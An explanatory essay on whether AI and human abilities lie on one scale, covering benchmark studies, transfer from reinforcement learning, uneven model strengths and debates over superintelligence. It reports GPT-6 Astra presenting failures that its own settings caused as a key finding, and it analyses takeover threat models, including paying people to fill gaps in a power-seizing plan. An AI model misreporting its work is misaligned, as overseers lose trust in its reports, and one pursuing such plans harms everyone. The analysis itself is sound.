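A general factor among AI models does not imply that people and models belong on one scale, just as a *g* within a species does not imply a *G* across species. In 2026, researchers tried to extend the capabilities index to people by adding nine groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

A single axis could not fit all the benchmarks. In the index's formula, if two benchmarks have the same slope, the one with the lower difficulty is easier for every person and AI model. But most people get nearly full marks on certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do well on the science and badly on the puzzles. Giving either benchmark the lower difficulty would therefore be wrong for one of these groups. To keep a single axis, the researchers had to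 leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

They then modeled every test-taker as having four abilities, which each benchmark could weight differently. Judging by the benchmarks that depended most purely on each ability, the four were fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, performance on long practical tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the analysis far better than a version with one ability did. As of late August 2026, it placed the best models above every human group on science, roughly level with skilled generalists on practical tasks, and probably between average people and experts on the puzzles. The science benchmarks mostly test knowledge of facts from across a field, so the models' lead there does not mean they were better scientists.

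These positions are much less certain than the finding that a single axis fails. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new version of a model tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on the puzzles.

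People and models can also lose marks on the same test for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people and 10 models the task of finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, and a written record of their moves raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. In one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that added no new information.

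Across the team's tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions that people found harder. They were also the two strongest models, so models' patterns of errors may become more like people's as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

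## How far AI competence spreads, and how uneven it is

A language model that scores well on maths benchmarks usually scores well on coding benchmarks too, but this correlation does not show whether training a model on maths would make it better at coding. To find out, researchers can train a model on one subject and test it on others. They can also start with identical copies of a model and train each copy differently, which nobody can do with people.

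### From one program per task to one model for many

Until recently, the best AI systems, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, each did one job. Language software was specialised too, so a company that wanted to translate letters, sort complaints and summarise reports needed a separate program for each, usually trained only on that task. Large language models have since replaced many of these programs. OpenAI, for instance, sells GPT-6 Astra as a single model that can fill in forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data and build a website.

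Specialised systems, then, have not won in language and office work, contrary to what Goldfeder and colleagues would lead us to expect. But this doesn't show that learning one task helps with another. Training text contains translations, summaries, code and exam answers, so a model could have learned each skill separately from examples of that skill.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 freely available models trained to reason. To measure transfer, they divided a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain on maths tests. For most of the models that had become good at maths, the improvement did not carry over to other subjects.

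Training method was the best predictor of transfer. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts the problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more, but they also differed from the others in size, design and training data.

The team therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, using only maths problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. Both then took four maths tests, four tests of other kinds of reasoning, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The table gives average scores in per cent.

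| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on maths improved scores on every group of tests. The second row exaggerates the benefit, because most of the gain came from one planning test. Scores on that test rose from 11 per cent to between 65 and 69 per cent with either imitation or reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the original model had not given its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, imitation brought almost no gain, while reinforcement learning still brought nearly ten points. It added 15 points in graduate-level science and 11 in programming, but less than 3 on medical questions, perhaps because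 those depend more on remembering facts.

The copy that imitated solutions got much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. On one test its score fell from 36 per cent to 2, possibly because it had stopped answering in a form the scoring could recognise rather than because it had lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation because it shifts the model's internal activity less. By their main measure, activity on maths problems shifted by 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the two copies' scores differed most, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2. The size of the shift therefore does not by itself explain the damage.

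In a later experiment, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program could check its answers. One transfer test used school arithmetic problems. The model's score rose from 83 to 88 per cent after reinforcement learning, but was about 82 per cent after imitation alone. The original model already formatted its answers to these problems correctly, so the gain probably didn't come from better formatting. This is good evidence of transfer, but only from one kind of maths to another.

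People who practise a memory task hardly improve at reasoning, so the model's gains in science and programming after practising maths are striking. However, it had already learned from a lot of text about both subjects. Practising maths may have taught it to work in steps and check its results, which helps in any subject that needs several steps. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called such a habit an identical element.

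### Choosing the practice and the reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separately varied the requests that a model practised on during reinforcement learning and how it earned rewards. The rewards came either from a program that checked for the right answer or from a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores the quality of a reply.

Improvement in maths and programming depended little on which requests a model was trained on, or on whether a reward model or an answer-checking program scored its replies. A model trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved at maths almost as much as one trained on maths problems. Transfer from maths to chat was weaker. Models got much better at open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, only when trained with a reward model, and they gained more when the training requests were more open-ended. With the answer-checking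 program, gains on these tasks levelled off whatever the requests were.

If chatting improves a model's maths nearly as much as maths practice does, neither kind of practice can have taught it much new maths. Both probably brought out abilities that the model had already acquired from its original training text. Each run took only about 20 to 27 hours on one graphics chip, a tiny amount of computing compared with the original training. These experiments therefore show that a little extra practice can improve how a model uses many skills it already has. They are much weaker evidence that a model can learn law, say, by studying chemistry.

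The results on open-ended tasks partly support Cosmides and Tooby, who argued that success means different things in different parts of life. A standard that works for judging equations worked poorly for judging conversation. But the same learning method worked with both kinds of reward, so the models did not need a separate mechanism for each.

Subjects also differ in how much practising them helps with others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models in several subjects and found that the benefit to the rest varied sharply with the subject practised. A model can progress rapidly in one subject without gaining much elsewhere. The paper proposes choosing what to practise next partly by estimating how much it would help with other subjects. Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction improves its score on the current subject, so practice should also help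 with any subject that calls for adjustments in a similar direction. The share *s* in the earlier formula for divided effort would then also depend on which subject of a pair the model had practised.

### A proof, a cipher and some proteins

Whatever the mixture of transfer and separate learning, the resulting models can now do expert work in fields that have little in common. In October 2026 they overturned a central assumption of theoretical computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the choices can take 2*ⁿ* attempts, and the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with *n* (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

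*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a faster method. Its running time is still 2 raised to some power, but that power becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* increases. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has independently reported a similar result from one of its internal models.

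In the same month, The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reported success at a very different task, deciphering a military briefing that one of Napoleon's generals had received in 1809. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of the briefing. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs normally done by different specialists. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, says AI is opening such codebreaking, once the work of scholars and dedicated hobbyists, to non-specialists.

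General models are also being used in AlphaFold's field. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed, and that 35 attached to their targets. A general model can clearly do useful work in this field, but the result does not settle whether Goldfeder and colleagues were right to doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match AlphaFold. Designing a protein is a different task from predicting a protein's shape, and we cannot tell from the number of successes how a specialised design program would have done with the same targets.

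The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that AI is good at "things that involve lots of searching and testing", such as mathematics and code-breaking. (Readers of the post linked to an attempted refutation of the cipher solution that prompted it.) His description also fits the three cases here, because a computer can check a proof, a wrongly decoded letter will usually be gibberish, and a laboratory can test whether a protein attaches to its target. The subjects are unrelated, but each has a good test of success, so these cases show more breadth in subject than in type of task.

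### Uneven strengths

Models do worse when success is harder to define. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their own work at Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but all of the work would have needed revision or been unusable.

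The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow when designing a graphic, yet it produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

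In a second round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Leading the index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

A model that leads overall can also be a poor choice for one kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. Lee had found that its predecessor also did worse than a Claude model in that field, so the weakness does not seem to be an accident of one test.

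Paid freelance work is harder still. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Part of the increase may be due to the software around the models, which the researchers also improved.

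Models also make mistakes on questions that almost anyone can answer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models on 2,876 questions about images, chosen to be easy for people, on skills such as counting objects, reading text and following a moving object. It found consistent weaknesses in the models.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew up a broader profile in *A Definition of AGI*, using ten abilities from a later version of Carroll's hierarchy. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. With the ten abilities weighted equally, its total was 57 per cent. Someone who thinks a mind needs all ten could instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so that a single zero makes the total zero.

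Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase reasonably describes a model with great breadth and surprising gaps. But people's abilities are uneven too, and they look less uneven than they are partly because we choose human abilities as the standard.

### Whether training data act as a niche

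Like an animal adapted to its surroundings, a model is shaped by the text it learns from and the tasks that earn it rewards. If these act as its niche, it should be strongest where examples are plentiful and success is easy to check, and weakest where either is missing. This broadly matches the record. Models tend to be strong at maths and programming, which have vast numbers of worked examples and reliable ways to check an answer. They tend to be weaker at planning research, because a good plan has no simple test, and at counting visible objects, which people learn to do by looking and write little about.

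This supports part of the niche argument. An AI's strengths and weaknesses depend on how it was developed, so a high score in one area doesn't reliably predict its performance in another. The argument is also right that there is no natural way to combine different abilities into one total, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 rank in opposite order on maths and software engineering.

But a mind can be fitted to its history without being narrow. A model trained on text by lawyers, chemists, programmers and poets draws on knowledge from many ways of life and can work in all their fields. The closest comparison is the human cognitive niche, which also seems to have favoured broad ability.

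A model's range also depends on how it learns, not only on the data. Huan's team trained two copies of Qwen on the same maths problems but with different methods. One copy improved at other tasks, while the other got worse at many of them. The idea of a niche does not explain this difference.

Models are also not limited to repeating what is in their data. No training text could have contained the method for 3-SAT, because nobody had found it. But its ingredients were available. Anthropic's references include earlier work on satisfiability, as well as papers on tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions) and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The model may have found the method by combining known ideas from distant parts of mathematics, much as Cosmides and Tooby think people improvise by recombining familiar elements. If so, it is unclear how a model would cope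 with a problem whose elements are unfamiliar. But people would have the same limit, and a model could still find results within it that every human expert had missed.

A model's niche can also change much faster than an animal's. Natural selection takes many generations to fit a species to new conditions, while developers can add data or rewards as soon as they notice a weakness. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October 2026, the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues have already dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Weaknesses in vision have lasted longer. MMVP, an earlier benchmark that *HumanSightBench* builds on, identified kinds of visual pattern that models misread, and models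 still fail on images in *HumanSightBench* that people understand at a glance.

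## What the argument does to the case for superintelligence

AI models with uneven abilities today might still become *superintelligences*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as intellects that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some critics think the argument from niche-adapted minds shows that this is impossible, or even meaningless. Whether they are right depends on which argument for superintelligence they are answering, because only some put all minds on one scale.

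### Kelly's five claims

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly disputes the prediction that AI will become far smarter than people and take over. He identifies five assumptions behind it and answers each with a claim of his own.

Kelly's first claim is that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He criticizes a graph in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that puts small animals and geniuses on one line, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that science has no evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AIs to have specialized abilities like this too, and says we should see them as "artificial aliens" whose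 main value is that they think differently from us.

Kelly's list favors his argument because most of its animals are distantly related and have very different bodies. Primates are easier to rank. But even if no two species could be ranked, "smarter than humans" could still have a meaning. Kelly predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction makes sense only if we understand what it would mean for a machine to do everything we do better, and such a machine would be smarter than people in a clear sense.

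Kelly's second claim is that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs will not either. He argues that the human mind occupies a corner of the space of possible minds because it evolved to help our species survive on this planet. He adds an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind would do many things passably and none very well.

The rule compares a generalist with the best specialist at each task, but a superintelligence only has to beat people. It could be worse than the best specialist at every task and still be much better than people at all of them. Trade-offs would prevent this only if people were already close to the best that a general mind could be, and Kelly gives no evidence that they are.

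Third, Kelly expects that a silicon machine could not think like a person at a useful speed, because any computer can imitate any other only if it has unlimited memory and time. He may be right, but a machine could outdo people without thinking as they do. Fourth, he argues that every ability has a limit and asks why people might not already be near it, but he has no evidence about where the limits are.

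Kelly's fifth claim is his best. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he says, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. The need for experiments would limit how fast a superintelligence could change the world, but it doesn't show that one could not exist. The argument would also be just as good if intelligence did have a single dimension.

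Kelly ends by granting that he could be wrong. He compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern policy.

### The center fielder

The computer scientist Edward Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true. A machine can outperform us without being unlimited or resembling us.

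Felten's example is baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with both accuracy and power. Every center fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these skills, so we can call them better players without a formula for combining the skills. (This is dominance again.)

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make a center fielder but not which ones make up intelligence. This is a fair point about comparing skill by skill. But a professional whose injured arm made him throw worse than Felten would probably still be the better center fielder. The aim of baseball is to outscore the other team, and that aim determines how much a good throw is worth compared with a good hit. Many arguments about AI also name an aim, such as designing better computers or winning a war. The aim determines how much each skill matters, so we can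 compare minds for that purpose even if no general scale could rank them.

### Chollet on minds and their situations

François Chollet, who later proposed the measure of learning efficiency, argues in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet says that human and octopus brains are each specialised for their own way of life, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He adds that people with extremely high IQs do not gain power in proportion. He also argues that no individual could build an AI without the rest of civilisation, and infers that no single AI will be able to build a better one alone.

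Yudkowsky agrees that no mind is completely general, but says people solve a much broader problem than octopuses do, which is why people have walked on the Moon. He explains what "broader" means by comparing ways of predicting a coin that may be biased.

1. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent.
2. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).
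3. A person can also notice patterns, such as a head followed by two tails, over and over.

If a coin lands heads 7 times in 100, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 8/102, or about 8 per cent, while the first predictor still predicts 73 per cent. If the coin repeats the three-flip pattern for 30 flips, Laplace's rule gives heads 11/32, or about 34 per cent, but a person will be almost certain what comes next. Each predictor does well in more kinds of world than the one before it, and does only slightly worse in the worlds that suited the earlier one. One learner can therefore be more general than another even if we have no overall score for either.

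Octopuses and people fit this pattern less neatly, because an octopus can control eight flexible arms and a person has never had to. Yudkowsky admits that the part of our brain that controls movement might be as inflexible as the 73 per cent rule. But he thinks people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they have learned to fly aircraft.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with science. Chollet's emphasis on the environment deserves more weight here, because most sciences lack the easy and reliable practice that Go allows. A program can play Go against itself any number of times, and the rules always determine who won.

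Chollet's argument from geniuses is weaker. Human brains differ little in size and basic design, so the limits of the cleverest people are weak evidence about the limits of a machine with a different design. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees, who have bodies and surroundings too, and the passages he quotes from the essay don't address this.

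In a later post, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. According to Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so further improvement eventually becomes marginal. Towell accepts that intelligence isn't a quantity like height but calls the post "mostly wrong". Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, a learner can end up far more capable than an equally efficient one if it has had a thousand times as much experience.

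### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended Kelly's conclusion in a July 2017 essay, which he later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasts a "deistic" view of intelligence, as a dial that runs from a rock to a god, with an "evolutionary" view of it as adaptation to some small part of the space of all problems.

Hoel asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but nobody could build it, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit in another. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. No single brain or network, he says, could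 play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers quickly and plan world domination. He relies on a looser principle, that gains in one place bring losses elsewhere, rather than directly on the no-free-lunch theorem.

The superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, but Bostrom's superintelligence has to beat only humans, who are not especially good at factoring. One of Hoel's readers adds that speed also has an upper limit, the speed of light, but machines can stay far below it and still be very fast by human standards.

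A blogger called Kaura gives a longer answer to both Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura argues that human civilisation is already fairly close to being a superorganism. People can't survive everything a tardigrade can, but they can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to.

Kaura also argues that many of the trade-offs in human brains come from biology. A bigger brain uses more energy, gives off more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons can't become much smaller, because the channels in their membranes sometimes open at random, and this is enough to make a very small cell fire by mistake. People have also had to devote some of their ability to getting along with their group. A data centre would not have these problems but would have others, and Kaura accepts that nobody knows how soon they would matter.

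Another of Kaura's arguments is less convincing. Kaura says that if mental abilities traded off against one another, people who were good at one would tend to be bad at others, but in fact the abilities correlate positively. But differences between people could hide trade-offs within each brain. Similarly, a family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, yet families with bigger houses usually have better cars, because some families have much more money than others.

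In his update, Hoel concedes that a single AI system can now do well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects to see AI with general abilities equal to a human's in his lifetime. He still doubts that it will have the almost magical powers that Bostrom describes. The remaining disagreement is about how far a machine could surpass people, and we can't determine that by analogy with animals that compete in different environments.

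### Good's explosion and Bostrom's fields

The statistician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion* in 1965. In a passage quoted in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

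Good's definition covers a list of activities without combining them into one measure, and his reasoning uses only one of them, the design of machines. A machine that was brilliant at designing its successors but couldn't follow a conversation would start the same process. His conclusion that people would be left behind in general holds only if other abilities improve along with design. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy and people the advantage in imagination.

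*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) also defines superintelligence field by field. A superintelligence must be vastly better than the ablest people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue does not qualify, because it only plays chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

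Someone has to choose which fields count, and the list would presumably leave out finding buried seeds. The word "vastly" also requires some way to judge the size of a lead. That is easy when a machine proves in an hour what experts have failed to prove for decades, but there is no obvious way to do it for general wisdom. People will therefore disagree about borderline cases, though they would have little to disagree about if a machine were far ahead of the best experts in every field they could think to list.

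### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers examines two versions of Good's argument. The first assumes that we can measure the intelligence of any system. Chalmers calls a machine *AI+* if it is more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If an AI+ can build a machine significantly more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, there will eventually be AI++.

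Chalmers points out that the argument can succeed with one measure and fail with another. Suppose four generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that each seems twice as intelligent as the one before. If we replace every score *x* with 1 − 1/*x*, the scores become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The machines and their order are the same, but now progress seems to be slowing down, and no later machine will score 1. Chalmers answers that we should use only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. This is hard to accept for very unfamiliar minds, because our intuitions come mostly from comparing people with one another.

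The second version does without intelligence altogether. It needs three things:

1. a self-amplifying ability *D*, such as programming, where a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it;
2. people who can build a system with more of *D* than they have themselves;
3. another ability *H* that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, which will reach any level we choose if *D* becomes high enough.

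(Chalmers calls the first ability G, but this is unrelated to the *G* of species comparisons.) If the first machine has *δ* times as much of *D* as its makers, the *n*th machine will have at least *δⁿ* times as much. A hundredfold increase takes seven generations when *δ* is 2, or 49 when *δ* is 1.1. If the gains shrink, there may be no explosion. For example, improvements of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, halving each time, compound to no more than about 21 per cent.

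This version does not rank whole minds. But "proportionately" requires units for *D*, and "10 per cent more programming ability" is no clearer than "10 per cent more intelligence". One solution is to measure how long a fixed piece of research takes, because time has units. We could then say that one machine does the work twice as fast as another, though the figure might be different for another piece of research.

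We can use the evidence about minds to test one part of the argument, the requirement that *H* rises with *D*. If better programming did not bring better science or diplomacy, we would see an explosion in programming and little else. Chalmers calls this a *correlation obstacle* and warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. He replies that *D* doesn't have to bring *H* directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have *H*. For example, a machine that was hopeless at diplomacy might still train another machine to be good at it.

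This reply works even in what Epoch AI calls a contingent world, where every skill must be developed separately, because AI researchers could do that work. They would still need examples of good diplomacy, or some way to test for it, and skill at programming provides neither. The niche argument therefore bears on Chalmers's second version. It gives a reason to doubt that improving one ability will improve all the others, though it can't show that the conclusion is meaningless.

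Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or machines might choose not to build the next generation. Thorstad, a critic of the whole hypothesis, objects to its assumptions about growth.

Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*. Suppose designers who are themselves computer programs need two years of work to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Without physical limits, all the doublings would happen within four years. This argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because speed has ordinary units. It is more vulnerable to Kelly's fifth claim, since faster designers would still have to wait for factories to make the new chips.

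### The abilities that confer power

People worry about superintelligence mainly because of what it might do if its goals conflicted with theirs, and many human abilities hardly matter to that threat. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, lists six that would matter: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom counts a machine as having one of these "superpowers" only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. It would not have to start with all six, because a machine good enough at AI research might be able to give itself social skills.

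Kaura makes a similar point against Kelly. The danger from a machine depends on how well it can predict and influence the world when people oppose it, whether we call its abilities higher intelligence or a different style of thinking. A machine that miscounts the objects in a photograph might still be able to break into a bank's computers.

Uneven abilities could still make a machine less dangerous. Suppose a plan to seize power depends on five skills, and a machine has a 95 per cent chance of success with each of the first four but only a 10 per cent chance with the fifth. If the chances are independent, the whole plan has about an 8 per cent chance of working. The machine could improve its chances by paying people to do the part it is bad at, so a gap in its abilities is a safeguard only if it can't get help.

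Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in the summary, doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom noted that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answers that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good objection to inferring power from brain size or from general intelligence. It is weaker against an argument from particular abilities, since it is easy to see how a machine that outdid everyone at hacking and strategy might gain power.

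Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any generalist, which might suggest that people could defend themselves with narrower, better systems. Kaura replies that people might not know which specialists they needed, and that a sufficiently able general system would also be better than people at building them.

### What the argument does damage

A curve of "intelligence" that climbs from a mouse past Einstein has no units on its vertical axis. Whoever draws it can make it steep or flat, as with the rescaled scores of the four machines, so its shape is not evidence that AI will soon far surpass us. Sceptics' claims about the rate of progress are no better founded, because they also lack an agreed unit. Chollet wrote that civilisation's ability to solve problems has improved at a "measurably linear" rate, and Kelly that intelligence isn't growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it".

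The niche argument also counts against the idea that AI will overtake people at one moment. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, much less time than reaching human level. This treats human level as a single point that a machine reaches and then passes. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, and the uneven abilities of today's models fit his forecast better.

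A machine could be far ahead of people at most abilities by the time it matched them at its weakest, so there might never be a machine that was simply as intelligent as a person. Anyone who waited for "human-level AI" before taking precautions might find that the dangerous abilities had arrived years earlier. One of Kaura's readers argues that AI will improve slowly if minds are bundles of specialised parts, because developers have to improve each part separately. But a single part can improve very quickly, as happened with the game *Slay the Spire*.

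Finally, excellence in one field is weak evidence of excellence in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a similar warning about IQ scores. A model that finds a faster way to solve 3-SAT may still be unable to run a company or negotiate a treaty. To infer ability in one field from ability in another, we need to know how closely the two are correlated in machines of that kind.

### Two positions from November 2026

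Forecasters at the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They all now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. This reasoning is close to Chalmers's second version, with AI research as the self-amplifying ability, measured by the speed of research.

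They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Like Bostrom's definition, this forecast is about a list of tasks, so it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence either. It does depend on skill at AI research bringing a great many other skills with it within a year or so, and faster research at one company is only indirect evidence of that.

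In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, it will be the kind of correlation obstacle Chalmers described. They also expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do, a view that resembles Kelly's complaint about thinkism.

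The two groups can therefore argue about the future of AI without settling what intelligence is. AI research is a good place to test their disagreement because it includes both kinds of task. A program either runs or fails, but it can take months to learn whether an experiment was worth doing, and Epoch AI's staff found that models were worse at tasks requiring this sort of judgement. If models remain bad at choosing experiments, automated research will speed up less than the AI Futures Project expects. If they become good at it, the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe will have started to close in the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion.
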